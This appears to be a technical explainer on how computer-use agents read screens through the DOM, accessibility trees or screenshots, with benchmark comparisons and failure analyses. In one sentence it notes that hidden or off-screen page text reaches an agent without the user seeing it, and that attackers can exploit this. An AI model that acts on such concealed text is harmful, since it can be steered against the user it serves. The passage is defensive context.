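By default, Browser Use leaves out frames from other websites. If a shop embeds a payment company's form in its refund page, the agent won't find the form's fields in its list of page elements until a developer turns on the setting that includes those frames.

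Browser Use's co-founder, Zunic, no longer recommends this kind of architecture. He argues in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses* that models learned CDP during training and that every prepared `click()` or `type()` command restricts them. Browser Use now also offers Browser Harness, which lets the model write its own CDP commands and add any missing helpers. This should help with unusual controls that the list omits or describes badly. But the older design always checks whether each element is visible and uncovered, while a model writing its own commands has to remember to do so. As of November 2026, Browser Use still offered the Python library.

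### How the two compare

Accessibility trees cover more kinds of software than the DOM does. An agent can use them in a spreadsheet program, a phone's settings or a file manager, none of which has a DOM. Within a browser, the DOM covers more of the page, because it includes elements that the accessibility tree omits. Some desktop applications are web pages in their own window, and an agent may be able to use the DOM there too.

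The DOM is also much larger. Zhang, Chen and colleagues put the DOM of a real web page at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. In their system, Prune4Web, a model writes a short Python program that scores elements by their relevance to the task, so the model doesn't have to read them all. An accessibility tree is usually shorter because it leaves out most styling and layout, but its length depends heavily on the format. The upvote button takes more than 400 characters in the Linux capture and would take fewer than 30 in Playwright's format.

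The DOM and the accessibility tree also treat hidden content differently. The DOM contains closed menus, inactive tabs and old dialogs that the page has hidden but not deleted. The accessibility tree normally leaves these out, but it can include text that developers placed off screen for blind users, and it can omit something visible if a developer has marked it as decoration. Either one can therefore give the agent text that a person watching the screen never sees, and an attacker can exploit this.

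Application developers write accessibility labels for people who use screen readers, so a good label describes what a control does. Blind users are a minority of most applications' customers, however, and a developer who doesn't use a screen reader may not notice that a label is missing. Identifiers and class names in the DOM are for other programmers. A name such as `refund-button` is helpful, but many sites generate meaningless names automatically and change them with each new version.

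### How complete accessibility trees are

The most detailed recent measurement is *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which examines AndroidControl, a dataset of screens recorded in 2024 while people carried out tasks on Android phones. Researchers use the dataset to train and test agents.

On Android, developers can give an element a content description, a short name for something that shows no text. The study treats an element as needing one if it has no visible text and is either an image or something the user can operate. Coverage is then a simple fraction:

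coverage = (elements that need a description and have one) ÷ (elements that need a description)

Of about 1.46 million elements that needed a description, 57.3% had one. Coverage was 72.3% for buttons, 58.4% for images and only 27.2% for inputs, which include text fields, checkboxes and switches. Some text fields have a hint, such as "Enter amount", that can serve as a name, but counting hints raised coverage for inputs only to 31.0%. Low coverage for inputs is a problem because an agent that confuses two fields may enter correct information in the wrong one.

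The same study found coverage of 17.7% in Rico, a collection from 2017. About 10% of the descriptions in Rico were useless placeholders such as "button" or "image", compared with 2% in AndroidControl. The two collections contain different applications and were recorded differently, so these figures do not show how much Android applications improved between 2017 and 2024. The applications in AndroidControl were probably better maintained to begin with.

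Some of the 42.7% of elements without coverage are decorative images that need no description, and others get a usable name from a nearby label or from text inside them. An agent therefore misses less than the 57.3% coverage figure implies. But the figure is also too generous in other ways, because it counts descriptions that are fluent but wrong and leaves out controls that never appear in the tree.

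Tests of agents may also be easier than real use. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the controls that people tapped during the recorded tasks with the other controls on the same screens. Among tappable icons and buttons without text, 70.0% of those that people tapped had a description, against about 61% of the rest. Roughly 5.5 points of that difference arose because people tapped more on well-described screens, and 3.5 because they tapped the better-described controls on a given screen. If agents in real use need the less popular controls, a benchmark built from such recordings will make accessibility trees look more complete than they are.

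The study did not run any agents, so it cannot show how many failures missing descriptions cause. It found no relationship between how many controls had descriptions and how many steps people took, after allowing for how crowded the first screen was. This offers little reassurance about an agent that reads only the tree, because the people could see the screen.

There is less evidence for other platforms. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (August 2026) still left it to future research to measure how complete the trees are in real web and desktop applications.

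### Missing, wrong and duplicate labels

Suppose the shop replaces the word "Refund" with three icons for refunding, editing and deleting an order, and gives none of them a name. The accessibility tree now shows three nameless buttons. A person can recognise the dustbin icon as the delete button, but an agent reading the tree has to guess from the sequence of the buttons or ask for a screenshot.

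A wrong label is more dangerous than a missing one, because the agent has no reason to doubt it. A programmer might copy the code for the Refund button to make a "Cancel order" button, change the visible text and forget to change the ARIA label. The ARIA label overrides the visible text in the accessibility tree, so the tree would list two buttons named "Refund", one of which cancels the order. A screenshot would reveal the mistake, which is one reason to give the agent both the tree and screenshots.

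Correct labels can also be ambiguous. One task in *ComponentBench* has three similar small tables, named Orders, Invoices and Payouts, each with its own filters and "Apply" button. The agent has to filter only the invoices, but it can't tell from the name "Apply" alone which table a button belongs to. Developers can prevent this by giving buttons fuller labels, such as "Refund order 1042", which need not appear on screen.

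### References that go stale

A reference points to an element on the page as it was when the harness read it. If the page has changed since then, that element may no longer exist. This happens often on modern sites, which may rebuild a whole table to update one row. The Refund button in the rebuilt table looks the same as the old one but is a different element in the DOM.

Playwright treats references as valid only until the page changes. If the agent uses a reference that is not in the current snapshot, the command fails with an instruction to take a new snapshot. Most commands return a fresh snapshot anyway. This kind of failure wastes a step but does no harm.

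An old reference can cause harm if it still works but now points to a different item. Long tables often save memory by reusing the same few row elements as the user scrolls. The button that belonged to order 1042 may now belong to order 1067, with the same name and place in the DOM. A harness that checks only whether the element still exists will click it. Fallback selectors can cause a similar problem, because a search for a button named "Refund" near the old position may find the one in a neighbouring row. Before a payment, it is safer for the harness to check that the row still contains the expected order number.

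Browser Use can replay the clicks and typing from a successful run with new values, without calling the model at each step. If the page has changed and the developer has set the replay not to skip failures, it stops at the first step it cannot match. The earlier steps have already happened by then, so Browser Use warns users to check whether the form was sent before running the agent again, because the agent might submit the same request twice.

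The tree can also be out of date. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind people, notes that neither the DOM nor the accessibility tree always reflects the complete or current state of a web application. If the shop's page shows that a refund failed but doesn't update the label a screen reader would announce, an agent may read the old label and report success.

### Dragging

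To drag a card from one column to another, a person presses the mouse button, moves the mouse and releases the button. The page tracks the movement and may highlight a column, make room for the card or scroll. A command that specifies only the card and its destination has to produce the whole sequence of mouse events. If it sends only the final event, or moves the pointer to the destination in a single jump, the page may not register the drag.

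In *ComponentBench*, models passed 29.7% of drag-and-drop tasks with Browser Use and 72.1% with an accessibility tree, because Browser Use's element-level actions could not reproduce real drags. The problem lies in the available actions and has little to do with what the agent can read. Programmers who write their own scripts can use Browser Use's separate commands for pressing, moving and releasing the mouse, but an agent can use them only if they are among its tools.

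### Canvases and remote desktops

Some applications draw their whole display as a picture. Online design tools, maps and games often do this with a canvas, an area of a web page where a script paints shapes and text directly. The DOM then contains only one canvas element, whatever the picture shows, and the accessibility tree contains only one node unless the developers have built a separate description.

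Remote desktops have the same problem. If the shop's staff use an old stock program on another machine, their own computer receives only an image of it. The remote program may have an excellent accessibility tree, but the local operating system has no access to it. *OS-Omni* has tasks in which a desktop computer shows an Android phone in a window, and the agent must use both. The desktop's accessibility tree can include the window's frame and title bar, but not the phone's buttons, which are only part of the image.

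An agent may be able to get around this by connecting directly to the remote machine or phone and reading its tree, if the owner allows it. For charts and canvases, Playwright recommends using a screenshot along with the tree, so the model can see the content and click by coordinates.

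## Screenshots, mouse and keyboard

Pixel control works on canvases and remote desktops because it needs only a picture of the screen and a way to send mouse and keyboard input. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with function calling, which needs an integration with each service. With pixel control, a program's developers do not have to publish an API, label their buttons or know that agents exist. The shop's agent could use the old stock program on another machine as easily as the admin page.

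For *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built programs that let an agent view 3D scenes or videos and use on-screen controls to move around or select objects. The same agent design, with the same mouse and keyboard actions, won prizes in four research competitions. It came first in one that involved finding parts of a scanned room, such as the handle of a drawer.

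Sager and colleagues recommend screenshots even where text is available, because HTML differs greatly between sites while images are more uniform. Frontier agents favor the command line, which suggests that this advantage is often too small to matter when a text interface exists.

### One cycle of pixel control

Suppose the agent has to click the Refund button for order 1042 on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen. The harness first captures the screen as an image.

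The screenshot may then have to be shrunk. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* lists limits of 1,568 pixels on the longer edge and 1.15 million pixels in total for Claude 4.6 models. A 1920 by 1080 screen has about 2.07 million pixels, so the image shrinks to about 1430 by 804. OpenAI accepts up to 10.24 million pixels, enough for a 4K screen at full size, but larger images use more tokens.

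The model finds the button and writes its position in pixels as text, such as `click(879, 307)`. Some models instead use a fixed scale, such as 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the image.

The harness converts the position back to screen pixels:

```
x = 879 × 1920 / 1430 ≈ 1180
y = 307 × 1080 / 804  ≈ 412
```

Next, the harness asks the operating system to move the pointer there and press and release the mouse button. Nothing reports which control the click hit. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the harness can answer a click with just "OK". Only requests for a screenshot or an enlarged view need to return an image. The harness therefore waits for the application to respond and captures the screen again, and the cycle restarts.

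Input can go wrong even when the model chooses the right action. For *cua-speedrun*, a test of how fast agents complete desktop tasks, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that records the input it receives. With one common set of tools, 11 of 94 kinds of input failed. A request to type "<" produced ">", and accented letters disappeared, so "José" would become "Jos". Some harnesses had faults of their own. One scrolled up when asked to scroll down, and another released the Ctrl key before the click that needed it.

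### How scaling turns a small error into a miss

Suppose the Refund button is 20 pixels tall, running from 402 to 422 pixels below the top of the screen, and the button for order 1043 starts at 426. In the smaller image that the model receives, each button is only about 15 pixels tall.

If the model points 8 pixels too low, at 315 instead of 307, the harness converts this to 423 on the screen and the click lands in the gap between the buttons. With a full-size image, the same 8-pixel error would have put the click at 420, still on the correct button. An 11-pixel error in the smaller image puts the click at 427 on the screen and opens the refund for order 1043.

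The largest error that still hits the button is half its height multiplied by the scale of the image:

margin = (button height ÷ 2) × (image height ÷ screen height)

Here the margin is 10 × 0.744, or about 7.4 pixels. If the screen were 4K and the button still 20 pixels tall, the margin would be 3.7 pixels. Most 4K desktops enlarge their buttons, but design and engineering software can still have very small ones. The calculation assumes that the model's error stays the same size in pixels, but shrinking an image blurs small labels and icons, which could make the error larger.

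The miss is much larger if the harness doesn't correct for the shrinking. A click sent straight to (879, 307) lands 301 pixels too far left and 105 too high. The error grows with distance from the top left corner, so testing a button near that corner might not reveal it. This mistake can happen because Anthropic's API shrinks oversized images automatically. Anthropic therefore advises developers to resize screenshots before sending them, and says this change has the greatest effect on performance. For developers who shrink their screenshots, OpenAI reports good results with desktops set to 1440 by 900 or 1600 by 900.

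### How models learned to point

In 2023 and much of 2024, general-purpose models could describe a screenshot but could not reliably give the position of anything in it. Developers worked around this in two ways.

One method, Set-of-Marks, labeled each control on the harness's list with a number. The model replied with a number, and the harness clicked the center of the control with that number. The model didn't have to estimate a position, but the numbers could cover text on a crowded screen, and controls missing from the list got no number.

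The other solution was a separate grounding model. The main model described a control, such as "the Refund button in the row for order 1042", and the grounding model returned the control's position in the screenshot. This worked without a list of controls. But the grounding model had only the description to identify the target, so if the main model wrote just "the Refund button" and the screen showed several, the grounding model could return the wrong one's position.

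Aggarwal and Welleck argue that neither was necessary once developers trained general models on enough examples of pointing. Each example pairs a screenshot and a description of an element with the element's position. Software can produce these automatically because it already has a record of its elements and where they are drawn. A browser, for instance, can supply the name and position of every button on a page. The same labels that agents read in an accessibility tree can help train models that work without one. An icon with no name is harder to turn into an example, which may be one reason icons are harder for models than text.

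Some developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for pointing accurately. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this in *GroundAnything* with a small model built to locate things in images.

The developer Simon Willison noted in October 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could return coordinates on a screenshot, something earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do. By 2026, leading models wrote click coordinates as ordinary text, without needing marks on the screenshot or a second model.

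### Grounding tests in 2026

Researchers often measure grounding with ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 instructions for 23 professional applications on three operating systems, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). Its screenshots are high-resolution, and its targets are small and close together. The model gets one instruction and one screenshot and returns one point. According to *GroundCascade* (2026), an answer is correct only if the point falls inside the target, and an unreadable answer counts as wrong.

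Scores have risen a great deal. *MHVF* (2026) collects published results ranging from 31.0% for OS-Atlas-7B, an older grounding model, to 87.9% for GPT-5.5 when it could crop the image to look more closely. In September 2026, Yu and colleagues measured 93.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model found 94% to 99% of text targets, depending on the field, and 85% to 96% of icons. On ScreenSpot-V2, an easier test with ordinary phone, desktop and web screens, it scored 97.9%. Smaller models remain well behind on the professional screens. Yu and colleagues' own model, small enough to run cheaply, scored 76.0%.

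Small differences between papers mean little, because the prompt and image settings affect the score. Qwen3.5-9B scored 53.1% in Yu and colleagues' test but 65.2% in *BiGrounder* (2026). Kimi K3 scored only 25.4% in Yu and colleagues' test, although it completes most of the desktop tasks in *cua-speedrun*. Yu and colleagues mark the 25.4% as uncertain because the prompt or answer format may not have suited the model.

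Weaker models still seem to struggle largely because they can't see small controls clearly. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) raised the ScreenSpot-Pro scores of three models by 14 to 25 percentage points with a method that gives a model a closer look at selected parts of the screen. One of the models went from finding 14.1% of the icons in computer-aided design software to 40.6%.

Scores are lower on other tests. UI-Vision includes instructions that identify an element by its function or by its position relative to others. *GroundCascade*, which combines the answers of several models, reached only 72.3% on UI-Vision. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7% on the full set of 564 instructions in OSWorld-G, 54 of which ask for something that is not on the screen. Testing this is useful because a shop may remove the Refund button once an order has been refunded, and the agent should then report that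 the button is missing instead of clicking the nearest match.

A grounding score is not the p in the earlier formula for completing a whole task. If GPT-6 Astra got each action right 93.2% of the time and could not correct mistakes, it would complete about 26% of tasks that took 19 actions. But in *cua-speedrun*, it scored about 91% while averaging 19 actions per task. Most targets on an ordinary desktop are easier than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and many actions are keystrokes that need no pointing. The agent can also check the next screenshot after a miss and try again.

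### Targets that look alike

Retrying only works if the agent notices that it missed. A harness returns an error when it cannot find an element reference, but it cannot detect that a click at a screen position hit the wrong target. A click on empty space is fairly easy to notice because nothing changes, but a click on a similar control produces a plausible result. For example, the refund form for order 1043 may differ from the one for order 1042 only in one digit of the order number, the customer's name and the amount.

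The agent can request an enlarged view of the row before clicking, then check the order number on the form before confirming. Icons without text are harder to check, but hovering over one may show a tooltip that names it.

### Sliders, scrolling and menus

A button gives the agent some room for error, but every pixel on a slider can mean a different value. Suppose the shop filters orders by price with a slider 200 pixels wide that runs from $0 to $1,000. Each pixel is worth $5, so the agent cannot set the filter to $333 with the mouse, and an error of three pixels shifts the price by $15. If the page also has a box for the price, typing the number is much safer. Some sliders also respond to the arrow keys.

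Scrolling is also imprecise. One notch of the mouse wheel moves the page by different distances in different programs, so the agent has to scroll, check the result and adjust. Dragging works only if the harness carries out every mouse command in order. Aggarwal and colleagues found a harness that ran only the first command in each reply, so when the model issued a move followed by a drag, the harness only moved the pointer.

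Some menus stay open only while the pointer is over them. If the agent moves the pointer away to reach a submenu, or another window comes to the front, the menu closes and the next click hits whatever was underneath. Other items disappear on their own. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) includes a test in which an agent has to click a notification before it vanishes. The paper compares a screen that pauses while the model thinks with one that keeps running, since an agent may succeed on the first and be too slow for the second.

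### Content off screen

A screenshot shows only the visible part of a page or document. If the shop lists 400 orders and 25 fit on the screen, the agent may need 16 screenshots to read them all. It has to remember what it saw in the earlier ones, and if it stops scrolling too soon, it may conclude that an order does not exist. An agent reading the DOM could often search the whole list at once.

The *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) gives some evidence of how much a restricted view can hurt an agent's performance. An agent attempted the same 60 computer tasks under its normal conditions, with a screen reader, and with a screen magnifier, which enlarges one part of the screen and pushes the rest out of view. It completed the fewest tasks and took the longest with the magnifier. But it also had to operate the magnifier, so the smaller view may not account for the whole difference.

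### When the screen changes before the click

The model clicks based on a screenshot that is several seconds old. In one set of *cua-speedrun* trials, GPT-6 Astra and its harness averaged about 11 seconds per round of actions, excluding the computer's response time. If a new order pushes the rows in the shop's table down during those seconds, the click meant for order 1042 lands on the Refund button for order 1041.

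*One Step, Four Clocks* uses a moving balloon to show that a screenshot can be out of date by the time an agent clicks. Qwen3.8-27B correctly located the balloon in its screenshot, but the balloon moved before the click arrived, and the click missed by 84 pixels. A better grounding model would not have prevented the miss.

The harness can take another screenshot just before the click and cancel it if the screen has changed. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) explains why this is hard to do well. Comparing the whole screen catches a large new window, but a small animation can also cancel the click. Comparing only the area around the target avoids most of these false alarms but misses changes elsewhere. For the refund, the harness would need to compare at least the whole row, because the Refund buttons are identical.

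A screenshot can also come too soon after an action. Many harnesses avoid this with a fixed wait. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the standard software for OSWorld took about 2.5 seconds to click and return a screenshot, including a deliberate 2-second pause. They built a version that took under 30 milliseconds, but GPT-6 Astra's average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" box and received a screenshot taken before the box had appeared. It requested a second screenshot 5.8 seconds later, so it lost more time than it saved by skipping the pause. The agent could have requested a short wait, but Aggarwal and colleagues found that current models do not use such waits well, probably because they were not trained at these speeds.

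### What it costs in time and tokens

*Cua-speedrun* measures the time from when an agent receives a task until it stops, and the cost of its model calls. On the 50 tasks in its OSWorld set, GPT-6 Astra with little reasoning took about 90 seconds and cost $0.53 per task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well, taking 127 seconds and costing $0.11. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra with more reasoning averaged about 15 minutes and $7.39 per task.

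An agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, so the number of rounds strongly affects how long a task takes. When Aggarwal and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra take a new screenshot after every action, its time per task rose from 127 to 183 seconds with no change in score. More reasoning can save time if it prevents wasted steps. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task on the low reasoning setting and 268 on medium. On low, it wrote less but repeated actions that did not work.

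Each screenshot also uses tokens. Sample code from Anthropic assumes a limit of 1,568 tokens per image for its standard models, while the record returned by a refund function would take a few dozen. If the harness resends every earlier screenshot with each new one, the model processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 images over 20 rounds, or about 329,000 tokens at that limit. Providers usually charge less for repeated input, so the bill rises more slowly than the token count. Harnesses also discard old screenshots. The one that Aggarwal and colleagues used for Kimi K3 keeps only the latest three, which would reduce the 20-round total to about 89,000 tokens.

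GPT-6 Astra wrote 16% fewer tokens per task on the faster version of OSWorld than on the standard version, but the cost per task rose by 71%, from $0.53 to $0.91. The increase must have come from what the model read, including the screenshots from the extra rounds. Still, reading the unfiltered DOM of a real web page, at 10,000 tokens or more, would cost several times as much as reading a screenshot.

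## Trees, marks and pixels compared on the same tasks

To measure how often an agent succeeds with each view of the screen, researchers give one model the same tasks several times and change only the interface. *ComponentBench*, by researchers at Duke University and Amazon, does this with 2,910 short tasks on web pages, such as setting a date range, filtering a table or dragging a card to another column.

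### How ComponentBench works

Web developers assemble most pages from ready-made components such as menus, sliders and date pickers. ComponentBench has 30 tasks for each of 97 component types. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the tasks and Claude Code built the pages, nearly all with three popular component libraries. A person then completed every task twice to confirm that it was possible and to provide a baseline, averaging 2.7 actions and 4.8 seconds per task.

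The verifier counts only what the agent has committed, so choosing the right filter without clicking "Apply" is a failure. An agent gains no unfair advantage by reading more of the page, because the correct answer never appears in the page's text, DOM or accessibility tree.

The agent has 20 steps per task and works under one of four conditions. In the tree condition, it receives a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and acts by giving an element's reference. In the marks condition, it receives a Set-of-Marks image and acts by giving a mark's number. In the pixel condition, it receives a plain screenshot and acts by giving coordinates. These three conditions share a harness and allow one action per step.

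In the fourth condition, the agent works through Browser Use, which gives it a screenshot and a list of DOM elements. Browser Use allows up to four actions per step, so the agent can take up to 80 actions per task instead of 20.

### Results by model

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model passed.

| Model | Pixels | Marks | Tree and screenshot | Browser Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
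| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3 | 73.5 | 77.7 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5 | 54.4 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 12.6 | – | – | – |

Each figure has a margin of error of at most 1.9 percentage points. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens, ran only on pixel input and in its own harness.

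GPT-5 mini fell from 83.1% with a tree to 48.9% from pixels, the largest drop of any model. With marks, which let it name a number instead of a position, it recovered 29.6 of the 34.2 points it had lost, so its main difficulty was probably pointing to the right place rather than understanding the page.

Qwen3-VL-235B seems to have had a different problem. Marks raised its score by only 3.9 points over pixels, while the tree raised it by 26.5, so identifying elements by number helped this model little until it also had the page's contents as text.

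GPT-5.4 did slightly better with pixels (83.8%) than with a tree (81.5%), and clearly better than with marks (77.0%). This is surprising because the tree condition includes the same screenshot. The extra text may have distracted the model, or acting by reference may have worked less well for some controls than choosing an exact point. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the two conditions differ in both respects.

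Every model tested with Browser Use scored highest with it, though its extra actions account for part of that advantage. The choice of model also matters a great deal, since Gemini 3 Flash scored higher with pixels than any other model did with a tree.

### What clutter changes

GPT-5.4's small advantage from using pixels depends on how cluttered the page is. With no clutter, it passed 86.1% of tasks using pixels and 81.6% using a tree. With medium clutter, it passed 72.6% using pixels and 82.3% using a tree.

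These figures allow a rough estimate of when the tree becomes the better choice. Suppose a share s of the pages has medium clutter and the rest has none. The two views do equally well when the gains and losses cancel out:

4.5 × (1 − s) = 9.7 × s

This gives s ≈ 0.32, so GPT-5.4 would do better with a tree if more than about a third of the pages were cluttered. Only about 17% of ComponentBench's tasks have medium or high clutter, so GPT-5.4 could have scored higher overall with the tree on a test with more cluttered pages.

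Across models, medium clutter lowered scores by 14.3 points with pixels, 0.2 with a tree and 0.8 with Browser Use. Compact spacing, which pushes controls closer together, lowered them by 13.6 points with pixels and 4.5 with a tree. A crowded page gives an agent working from a screenshot more places to click by mistake, while a tree keeps a separate entry and reference for each control however close its neighbors are.

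The cluttered and uncluttered pages come from different tasks, so some of the difference could come from the tasks themselves. The tasks are unlikely to explain much of it, because the tree scores barely changed.

### Drag and drop, editors and sliders

No view was best for every kind of component. The next table shows pass rates for seven of ComponentBench's 14 component families, averaged over the six models that worked under all four conditions.

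| Family | Pixels | Marks | Tree and screenshot | Browser Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drag and drop | 57.4 | 31.8 | 72.1 | 29.7 |
| Sliders and other precise input | 56.2 | 53.9 | 53.8 | 74.0 |
| Text and code editors | 46.4 | 49.7 | 67.8 | 83.6 |
| Dates and times | 59.4 | 65.8 | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| Checkboxes, switches and similar choices | 79.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 97.2 |
| Dialogs, tooltips and other overlays | 80.7 | 88.6 | 91.0 | 96.4 |
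| Buttons, links and navigation | 83.1 | 89.9 | 96.1 | 97.3 |

Browser Use scored low on dragging because its actions are limited. Agents using marks scored almost as low, but this needs another explanation, because agents in the tree condition also act by reference and did far better. Marks may cover only elements an agent can operate. A card on a project board would then have a number, but the empty part of the column where it should go might not.

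The order is nearly reversed for editors. Browser Use passed 83.6% of these tasks, compared with 46.4% from pixels. In rich text editors, agents often found the right toolbar but could not select the text and keep it selected while using the toolbar.

A tree hardly helps with sliders, because finding the slider is usually easy. The hard part is dragging it to exactly the right value, and the text does not show how far to drag. Browser Use did better with sliders, though this may be partly because its extra actions gave the agent more attempts.

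Some of the hardest components for agents are trivial for people. Resizing a table column took the person 1.7 actions on average, but agents passed only 24.4% of those tasks. They passed 38.3% of tasks with a divider between two panes and 39.9% with a slider that sets a range. ComponentBench found no component that was hard for people but easy for agents.

### How the agents failed

The researchers used a program to classify 8,864 failed runs from the tree, marks and pixel conditions. In 20.2% of them, the agent found the right slider or meter but could not set the value. In 19.9%, it lost something temporary, such as an open menu or a text selection, before it could finish. In 11.6%, it left out the final "Apply" or "Save", and in 11.2% it chose the wrong target.

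A better view can often keep an agent from choosing the wrong target, but it does little to help an agent that forgets to save. This may partly explain why agents in the tree condition, which had both text and a picture, still left 10% to 23% of tasks unsolved.

The exact shares are uncertain. The program first assumes a cause based on the component, so it counts a failed slider task as a problem with setting the value unless the trace shows another cause. GPT-5.4 instead classified 2,752 failures by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from their logs and screenshots, with no separate category for sliders. Wrong targets were the largest group, at 31.6%. A second AI model reviewed 20 failures more closely and changed the category of five.

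In one task, GPT-5 mini had to drag the role "Editor" from a list of available roles to a list of assigned ones. Working from pixels, it grabbed the row above and assigned "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" as well but never removed "Admin". On a real system, that mistake could have given someone administrator rights nobody had requested.

In another task, GPT-5.4 mini had to set a meter to 42%. The bar was about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel represented about one percentage point. The agent moved it in smaller and smaller increments and ran out of time at about 28%. In a third task, GPT-5.4 mini misread a picture showing the correct order for some cards and concluded that they were already in that order. It spent all 20 steps repeating that it had finished.

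55.8% of the failed runs ended with the agent repeating the same action. This happened with every kind of failure, so the repetition usually showed that the agent was stuck but not why.

### Limits of the design

In every ComponentBench condition that includes a tree, the agent also sees a screenshot. The tree scores therefore show the value of adding text to a screenshot, and an agent with only the tree could do considerably worse.

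The pixel scores may be too low, because the GPT models received ordinary chat requests instead of using OpenAI's computer-use tool, and the screenshots in the shared harness did not show the mouse pointer. Claude Opus 4.6 did use Anthropic's computer-use tool, but in a custom harness and only on a separate set of 912 harder tasks. Working from pixels, it passed 65.4% of them and Gemini 3 Flash passed 60.9%. Gemini 3 Flash passed 84.5% of the same tasks with Browser Use, so scores from pixels were still much lower on difficult components.

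ComponentBench's pages probably favor trees, because they use popular component libraries, which supply many of the accessibility labels that custom-built controls often lack. Its tasks are also short, and its researchers have not tested how well its scores predict success on longer ones.

### The same comparison in 2024

Earlier tests compared views on longer desktop tasks, when models were much worse at pointing. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, with up to 15 steps for each. The agent received a tree, a screenshot, both, or a Set-of-Marks image. It acted by screen coordinates in every case except with marks. The tree listed the position and size of every element, so the model could calculate where to click without finding the element in a screenshot.

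GPT-4o completed 11.4% of the tasks with a tree, 5.0% with a screenshot, 11.2% with both and 4.6% with marks. Adding a screenshot to the tree did not improve its results. The order was different for other models. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with marks, at 7.8%, and slightly better with a screenshot than with a tree.

Cao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-4o on data-science software. The model completed 4.2% of tasks with a screenshot, 12.6% with a tree, 11.4% with both, and 15.6% when the researchers added marks. In both studies, GPT-4o scored more than twice as high with a tree as with a screenshot, but the results differ on whether marks help it.

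### The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard

By 2026, agents that used only screenshots had far exceeded all of these scores. The newer results come from a corrected version of OSWorld. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the benchmark's creators worked through about 300 reported problems, including websites that had changed or begun to block agents, ambiguous instructions, and verifiers that rejected correct solutions. Scores from before and after the corrections are not directly comparable, but the increase since 2024 is far too large for the corrections to explain.

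For the official OSWorld-Verified results, the lab runs the agents itself under common settings or checks recorded runs from institutions it trusts. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces those results as of August 7. Working from screenshots, without an accessibility tree or the ability to write code as an action, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 completed 83.4%. In the original OSWorld study, students who had basic computer skills but did not know the software completed about 72%.

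The highest score, 90.2%, belongs to Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a system that can also write code. It does not use a tree either.

This version of the leaderboard predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some later results exist for OSWorld 2.0, a separate test that Epoch AI describes as 108 long tasks averaging about 27 checkpoints each. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when only complete success counts, and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% with partial credit. The two runs used different versions of the tasks, and neither compared one view with another.

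### What a leaderboard can and cannot show

Claude Fable 5's score shows that screenshots can be enough for most of OSWorld's tasks, but these results don't establish that strong models no longer need trees. The leaderboard has no run in which Fable 5 had both screenshots and a tree, so we don't know how it would have done with both.

Trees are rare on the leaderboard. Among the entries above 35%, only those for the model Autoglm-os-9b used one. Limited to 50 steps, it scored 47.3% with a tree in August 2025, and a later version scored 48.0% without one. The later version may also have been better trained, so the similar scores don't prove that the tree was useless.

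Developers may leave trees out for other reasons. *OS-Omni*, a test that covers computers, phones and the web, uses screenshots because they are available on every platform. If most developers choose screenshots for convenience, screenshot agents will top leaderboards whether or not trees would help them.

The harness also affects the scores. Three systems on the leaderboard use Claude Opus 4.5 with a limit of 100 steps, allow code and make one attempt at each task, yet they score 66.0%, 74.5% and 76.3%. Changing the harness can therefore affect the score as much as adding a tree probably does, and comparing two entries cannot separate the two effects.

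*DSAgentBench* tests this more directly. Its agents attempted 275 data-science tasks on a Linux desktop, first with a screenshot alone and then with a screenshot and a tree. They used the mouse and keyboard both times, so only the observation changed.

| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.55 | 56.70 |
| GPT-5 | 23.63 | 29.81 |
| GPT-4o | 19.34 | 24.54 |
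| GPT-5 mini | 15.20 | 19.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.49 | 20.81 |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 8.13 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.55 | 4.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.17 | 9.21 |
| o4-mini | 1.82 | 2.55 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most informative case because it could already work well from pixels, completing 72.1% of OSWorld-Verified's tasks from screenshots alone. A tree still raised its DSAgentBench score by about 6 points, or around 17 tasks. That gain could be luck for a single model, but eight of the nine models did better with the tree. The exception, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, lost only about four tasks.

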